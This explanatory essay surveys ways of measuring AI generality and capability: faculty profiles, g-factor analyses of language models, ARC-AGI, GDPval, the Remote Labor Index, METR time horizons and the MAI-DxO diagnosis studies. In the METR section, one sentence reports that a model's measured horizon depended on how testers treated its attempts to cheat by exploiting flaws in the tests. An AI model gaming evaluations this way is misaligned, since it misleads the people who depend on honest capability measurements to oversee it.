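Burnell and colleagues also avoid a total score. Their framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want testers to measure it throughout.

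Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed. The resulting profile might show that a system beat 99% of people at reasoning and 30% at social cognition.

This adds the robust comparisons with people that Burnell and colleagues find missing from earlier work, including *A Definition of AGI*. But so far they have published profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They say that existing tests cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition poorly, and they are working with academics on new tests.

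Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would meet it. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be higher, though probably still well under half. A system that met the standard would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

### A common factor behind many scores

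In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain why.

To estimate *g*, researchers give many people a set of tests and calculate the correlation between every pair. They then look for the one weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, it captures this share of the variation:

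(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5/10, or 55%. In real human data the share is typically 40–60%.

People with higher *g* tend to do better at school and at work, but that doesn't establish what *g* is. Some researchers have identified it with the speed of mental processing or with a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate without a single general ability. In his account, each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because tests share some of them. Others suggest that abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds vocabulary, which makes further reading easier.

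Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to language models. Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Each model took the place of a person and each benchmark the place of a mental test. More than half the scores were missing, so the main analysis used 19 models with results on all five of the following:

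- MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science questions

One factor captured 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Some of this only reflects progress, because later models were better than early ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%, closer to the 66% that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in an earlier study of 591 models.

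The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the share of variation captured by the common factor, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers pursuing different designs and specialities. That is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample. A further drop to 64% comes from only four models and fewer benchmarks, too few to test statistically. No second factor passed Krakauer's significance test in any period with enough data.

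After Krakauer removed the common factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, but the method probably produced the average. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the common factor, so removing it leaves each model with scores that must add up to roughly zero. If these leftover scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests some difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

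### Why the factor needn't be inside a model

*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that lets it do well on a range of tasks, whereas a common factor is a pattern in the differences between individuals. Testing a single model can't reveal a common factor because it produces scores but no correlations.

The pattern can also have causes other than a single ability. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. A larger model trained on more data may likewise improve at both law and programming even if it handles them in separate ways. Krakauer notes that models share much of their training data and that developers deliberately improve them on well-known benchmarks. Controlling for release date doesn't remove these other causes.

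The common factor can also disappear without any loss of ability. If every model scored 100% on every benchmark, there would be no differences left for a factor to explain. The fall in the common factor that Krakauer reports therefore doesn't mean that models became less capable, and their scores rose over the same period.

Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor was better described as general achievement than general intelligence. It reflects what models have learned to do, and they found little evidence that it also reflects an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

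### Learning as the measure of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put learning into their definition by imagining an agent in surroundings whose rules it has to discover. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard quote in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025). Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

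Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
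- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ(*π*), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores well if it can succeed in many environments, especially simple ones, without knowing in advance which it is in.

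Nobody can compute this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of these may run forever, and no method can always tell which. Legg and Joel Veness showed in 2011 that researchers can estimate a version of the score by testing agents on randomly generated programs. The result still depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of each program and therefore the weights.

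The formula also gives an agent as much credit for knowledge its designers built in as for anything it works out itself. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to separate the two. He argues that a high score on a task shows skill, which a developer can buy with enough training data, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, his definition is roughly:

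efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

His full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks and over different ways of learning each one. Suppose two people reach the same level of Portuguese after 500 hours of study, but one already spoke Spanish and the other spoke only Japanese. The Japanese speaker learned more efficiently because they started with less relevant knowledge.

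Chollet's exact formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it also measures information by the lengths of shortest programs. His practical substitute was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that requires little prior knowledge or experience. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle, and solving it takes no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

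The percentage of puzzles solved still measures skill, so Chollet and colleagues also report the cost of each attempt. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Cost shows when a higher score comes from a longer search, although it isn't the same as experience in Chollet's formula.

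In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was still tied to the knowledge a model had gained in training. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 later that year are good evidence that leading systems can also learn unfamiliar games in few moves. But we can't use those scores to calculate a value for the systems in Chollet's formula, because nobody knows how much of what a model needed was already in its training data, and an LLM's prior knowledge is much harder to estimate than a Spanish speaker's.

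### Are people general?

Each of these approaches uses people as an example of general intelligence or as a yardstick for it. In a December 2025 interview, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputed that human intelligence is general. He argued that it is highly specialised for dealing with the physical world and other people. In his view, we are poor at many other things, such as chess, and seem general to ourselves only because we don't notice the problems we can't conceive of.

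Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but argued that the brain's design could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, let alone become so good at it.

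LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. If each is on or off, there are 2^(1,000,000) possible signals, and 2^(2^(1,000,000)) ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each storing 32 bits, could be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it could carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of those ways of sorting.

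The arithmetic is sound, but by that measure every possible brain and computer would be specialised. Almost all of those ways of sorting also have no pattern, and nobody would ever need them. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because assuming "enough time, memory and data" removes the limits that make one learner better than another. Neither argument helps much in comparing a person with an LLM, because that requires saying which tasks matter. Someone might reasonably call people general across the tasks people care about and specialised across all conceivable ones.

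### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think that researchers should measure generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence and would keep only the first, generality, which is the assumption that we want systems that do many tasks well. The other two are stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and realism, the assumption that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

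They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who assumes stability trains the robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The engineer who assumes realism looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, though the sports make conflicting demands. The engineer who wants only generality improves the robot's performance across all three. The story gives their view little support, since they stipulate how each robot turns out.

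They also point out that models rank differently on Chollet's puzzles than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. That is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle score, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence isn't a real property, because votes also reflect things like tone and length.

Dhar and colleagues first define a model's generality as its average score over a task distribution, which they call an environment, *Q*:

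generality = E[*f*(*t*)], with *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. This measure requires no theory of the mind, but it is an ordinary average and can hide the same unevenness. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure that accounts for difficulty. They plot a model's success rate against task difficulty and calculate how widely its successes are spread. Generality is 1 divided by that spread. A model that handles everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at everything harder should get a high value, while a model with scattered successes should get a low one.

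On its own, this second measure can rate a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula gives the weaker model a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 0.11, because the stronger model's successes cover a wider range. The measure can show how predictably a model's performance falls off, but it needs to be paired with a separate measure of how much the model can do.

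Their practical case for testing many tasks is stronger. They argue from learning theory that using *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the guaranteed limit on the gap between past and future performance by a factor of about √*n*, so with 100 tasks the limit would be about a tenth as large. The guarantee applies only if future tasks come from the same environment *Q* as the tested ones. Someone who wants to know how a model will do at paid work, for example, needs to test it on a sample of paid work.

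## Tests built from paid and practical work

To test a model on a sample of paid work, researchers first have to decide which tasks to include. A task is practical if someone needs the result, there is a standard for accepting it, and a person could earn money by producing it. Puzzle games don't meet this definition because nobody needs them solved. This is true even of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation paid people to play.

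A legal memo easily qualifies as a task for a test built from paid work. For example, a shop owner might need to know whether a lease allows subletting. Lawyers charge for such memos, and a senior lawyer can check that the memo gets the law right and answers the question. A language model could produce all of the work because the result is a document.

Caring for a patient also qualifies, since patients need it, hospitals have standards for it and nurses are paid to do it. But most of this work doesn't produce anything a nurse could hand in. A nurse helps a patient turn over, notices that he looks paler than yesterday and responds to whatever happens next. A test of a text-based model can cover the care plan and the handover notes, but a good score would show only that the model can write such documents.

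An open research question is a harder case. Someone may need the answer, and universities and companies pay people to look for it, but nobody can describe it beforehand. There may still be a standard for accepting an answer. A mathematician can check a proof she couldn't find herself, and an engineer can measure whether a new method trains a network faster. But if the question is which line of research looks most promising, experts may disagree for years about whether an answer was good.

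### GDPval

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has since published a test made of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o made these classifications using a US government list of what each occupation involves. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

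People from these occupations, with at least four years of experience and an average of 14, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the professional produced. Each task went through at least three reviews, and the writers revised tasks in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from 220 of them. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives examples such as replying to a dissatisfied customer who wants to return something and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices.

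An expert in the same occupation grades the results by reading the request and ranking two or more deliverables without being told who or what made them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which the expert rates its work as at least as good as the professional's.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8% and GPT-4o, an older model, 12.4%. These scores depend on experts' judgements, and any two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred the model's work in about 23% of the new ratings. In roughly 3%, they judged it catastrophic, meaning that using it could do real damage, as a wrong diagnosis would. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but the person's was better. The comparisons also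 weren't perfectly blind, because some models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

A score near 50% might suggest that a model could save an employer half the work. Patwardhan and colleagues show why the saving is smaller. A professional needs an average of 404 minutes for a task, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5. But someone has to review the model's work, which takes 109 minutes, and redo the task if the work isn't good enough. If GPT-5's work is good enough 39% of the time, the expected time is

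4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the professional 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone is 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won far less often, the same procedure takes longer than doing the task without a model. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of using the models, because a person can often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again.

OpenAI's second version of the test, GDPval v2, uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and led the models tested. That gain can't be added to the 2025 scores, because v2's tasks are different and harder.

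### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are realistic, but professionals wrote them for the test. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. They kept 43 after removing those that wouldn't suit a standard test, such as local photography, which is physical, and search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear.

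They advertised in each of these and bought samples of past work for $41 on average. They also collected some rarer kinds of digital work from elsewhere. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects in 23 Upwork categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

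An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Trained evaluators, who know which work is the freelancer's, then compare the two and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, particularly in design. They use an overall judgement instead, and evaluators agree more than 94% of the time. That rate is high partly because evaluators agree easily when nearly everything fails, so it may not hold now that agents do better.

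The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these rates for November 2026:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

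An automation rate of 41.3% is a share of the projects, not of the money they are worth. Every project counts equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000, so an agent that succeeds mainly on small jobs will have a higher automation rate than its share of the earnings. The projects are worth $143,991 in total, and Mazeika and colleagues also defined a measure of dollars earned, which would show the difference.

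### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures ability as a length of time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays specialists to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, checks the results mostly by software and fits a curve:

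*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

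Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

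Estimates for newer models have therefore relied on extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's own index of model ability to put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

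The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long ones and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how testers treated its attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

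Even if AI time horizons grow at a reliable rate, the difficulty of the tasks may not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

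The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours in early 2026. Naam compares this with data on how AI performs for staff at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for flawed requests, and at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do.

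The comparison is inexact because METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast, so a task METR rates at four hours could take an OpenAI engineer who knows the project as little as 24 minutes. That would account for much of the gap, though Naam calculates that the full difference for current models is more than thirtyfold. Some of the rest probably comes from METR's clear instructions and automatic checks. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Its chart is good evidence of rapid progress on self-contained technical tasks, but a poor guide to how many hours of someone's job a model can take over.

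### Results nobody can describe in advance

These methods are harder to apply to research, because the testers don't have a finished deliverable to compare with the model's work. They may still be able to measure how good the result is. For example, if they ask a model to invent a method for training AI, they can measure how much it improves training and compare that with the improvement from a method that people invented, without specifying beforehand what the new method should look like.

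If the human method improved training by 20% and the model's method improved it by 5%, the model achieved a quarter of the human gain. The comparison works best if the model has never seen the human method, because otherwise it might copy that method rather than invent its own.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% of extra speed takes people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that fail, and costs about $2,500. Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent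 gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

METR's test gives agents a score to improve, but much research has no such score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies without one. Agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but a test of programming alone would have missed these failures.

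METR's November update supports the same conclusion. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of programming problems that software checks automatically, but software can't check whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

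### Why the scores differ

The same model can look nearly finished on one test of practical work and mediocre on another. Anthropic gives these results for November 2026:

| Test | What it covers | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (offline set) | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work, scored against a list of criteria | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
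| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

Scores differ partly because some tests cover more of a job than others. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% at finding the right place to click on a screen, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take it about 40 minutes on average. A long task requires many correct clicks and a sensible plan for what to click next. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer still, and the agent has to produce something a client would pay for.

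Task length also matters within a single test. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer. The median task in GDPval's published set takes 5 hours, less than half as long as the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, so length alone might lead us to expect lower scores on the index.

The instructions in GDPval are unusually complete, specifying where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing such details, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new employee would also do worse with a vague request, but could ask a colleague what it meant.

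File types matter because a client can't use a correct answer in a broken file. In GDPval, GPT-5 was the best model for plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 was better at slides, spreadsheets and other formatted files. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing removed the squares. Together with other changes to the instructions, this raised its score by 5 percentage points. So part of the original shortfall came from poor checking rather than poor knowledge of the work. The Remote Labor Index is harder in this respect because many of its projects involve 3D models, video, audio or design.

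The ranking of models can also depend on how their work is graded. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 is ahead of Opus 5.5 when graders score each model against a list of criteria, but behind it, by 1,785 points to 1,800, in a ranking based on direct comparisons. Which model is better for a law firm or a bank may depend on whether the client cares more about meeting every requirement or about the overall impression.

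All-or-nothing grading can also turn a modest lead into a large one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives credit for partly finished tasks. Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test whose main measure gives a score of zero for one material error, such as an invented citation. The tasks also differ, so grading may not explain the whole contrast. Strict grading probably suits legal work, though, because one invented case can make a whole memo unacceptable.

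Tests that require consistency are stricter still. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would require 91% accuracy on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. If the model always got some questions right and the others wrong, its single-attempt accuracy would be 62.5%. An employer should prefer the second pattern, because a few trials would show which questions not to give the model.

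In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead its index of general capability.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests includes physical work. GDPval covers registered nurses, but only the work they do at a computer, and it excludes occupations with too little computer work. High scores on GDPval therefore can't show that a model outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's definition of AGI requires.

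The tests also omit interaction with clients. GDPval gives the model complete requests and allows one answer to each. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed interaction with people, although a freelance designer may spend much of a job finding out what the client wants, showing a draft and learning that the client wants something else. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on confidential personal data, a company's own software or knowledge that nobody has written down.

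When a model makes a mistake in a test, nobody bears the consequences. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks penalize errors, let the agent run short of resources or involve working with others. A lawyer who signs a memo is responsible for it and may have to compensate the client if it is wrong. If a model writes the memo, a person still has to take responsibility for it and will want time to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues include the checking in their estimate of time saved, but they leave out the cost of a disastrous error, which in some fields could exceed everything saved on the other tasks.

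Most importantly, the testers have already decided what needs doing. Employers pay many people largely to make that decision. OpenAI's figures on its own research staff, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), show how much agents' success can differ between work that is already specified and work that includes deciding what to do. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 29% of the time at building environments to train and test models. They completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though some of that improvement may reflect changes in what staff asked them to do.

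Staff said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. Staff also thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions, but one wasn't at all sure this would stay true for long.

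## How to design a functional test

A functional test judges a system by the work it produces, regardless of how it works internally. Suppose an insurance company wants to test the claim "this system can do the written work of an insurance claims office". The company and its figures are imaginary, but any functional test involves the same decisions.

Microsoft's researchers faced most of them when they tested MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing illness. In this harness, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, and a further study appeared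 in *Science* in October 2026.

### Stating the claim

"Can do the written work" is too vague to test. A system that writes polite acknowledgements but gets every refusal wrong can do some of the written work. The company could replace the claim with a more precise one:

> The system writes documents for home and motor claims without human help. Senior staff accept its documents at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for documents by trained claims handlers. Each document takes at most 30 minutes and costs at most $5.

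A result could show this claim to be false. The claim covers only documents, not phone calls or inspections. The company should settle the wording before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to lower the standard for a system that narrowly fails.

### Sampling from the real workload

The task distribution should come from the office's records, not from someone's idea of a typical claim. The company counts the documents its handlers wrote over the past year, sorts them by type and picks claims at random within each type:

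| Type of document | Share of the workload | Tasks in the test | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements and requests for information | 45% | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Summaries of repair, police and medical reports | 25% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Settlement letters | 20% | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Refusals | 7% | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| Replies to complaints | 3% | 25 | 9 (36%) |

A sample of 200 in proportion to the workload would include only six replies to complaints, too few to reveal much about them. The company therefore tests more of the rare types and corrects for this afterwards. Senior staff accepted 108 of the 200 documents, or 54%, but the success rate on the real workload is the average weighted by each type's share:

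0.45 × 70% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.07 × 36% + 0.03 × 36% ≈ 60%

Leaving out a type of case can also hide a type of mistake. Nori and colleagues used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who didn't have one. An insurer that tested only disputed claims likewise wouldn't learn how often the system refuses routine claims it should pay.

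The *Science* study added 325 emergency department cases that were more typical, but these were selected too. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that they came from patients who were admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. This excludes the many people who go to an emergency department and are sent home.

### Deciding what counts as the system

The company has to specify the version of the model, its instructions, the tools it can use, what it remembers and how much help people give it. Changing any of these can change the score, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 did. The results for MAI-DxO on the difficult cases also depend on the combination of model and harness:

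| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |

These figures come from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* ("Microsoft develops a medical superintelligence"), which adds that GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without the harness. Most of GPT-5's success on the difficult cases therefore came from the model rather than the harness. But UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the harness also cut GPT-5's estimated cost of $8,400 per case by about $3,000.

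For the claims office, the company should test the system it would actually install, including its search tool for policy documents and its payment calculator. If the system keeps notes from one claim to the next, the company should run the claims in the order they arrived and clear the notes before repeating the test. If a handler answers the system's questions, the company can no longer say that the system works without human help.

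The test also needs a person or another model to play the policyholder, because a real handler might ask for a receipt and wait for the answer. Nori and colleagues used a model with access to the full case file, which they called the Gatekeeper. At first it answered "Not Available" when a doctor or AI system ordered a medical test that the published case didn't mention. That answer was a clue that the medical test was irrelevant, so the researchers had the Gatekeeper make up realistic results instead. Doctors then reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

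### Choosing the people to compare with

"Better than a human" could mean better than the average adult, a trained worker or a top expert, and any of them could work with or without tools. For the claims office, each comparison would answer a different question:

| People | Without tools | With the usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | Does the system know more about insurance than the public? | Does it do better than an untrained person with the manual? |
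| Trained handlers | Does it know more than handlers remember? | Could it take over their ordinary work? |
| Top experts | Does it know more than the best specialists remember? | Could it take over the most difficult claims? |

The company's claim is about trained handlers, who normally work with the policy, the claim file and standard letters, so they should have these in the test too. Withholding these materials would make the system look better without making it more useful.

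The MAI-DxO studies show how much this can matter. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system got 83.2% of the difficult cases right in the *Science* study, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%. The doctors could consult reference materials.

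In the first study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, and barred them from using search engines, AI models or any other outside source. The cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer. The doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* ("Microsoft has developed an AI that makes diagnoses step by step") gives both figures for the later study, 36% with textbooks and online resources and about 22% without. Access to references reduced the system's lead from about 61 percentage points to 47. That lead is still very large, and it is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on simulated cases of this kind.

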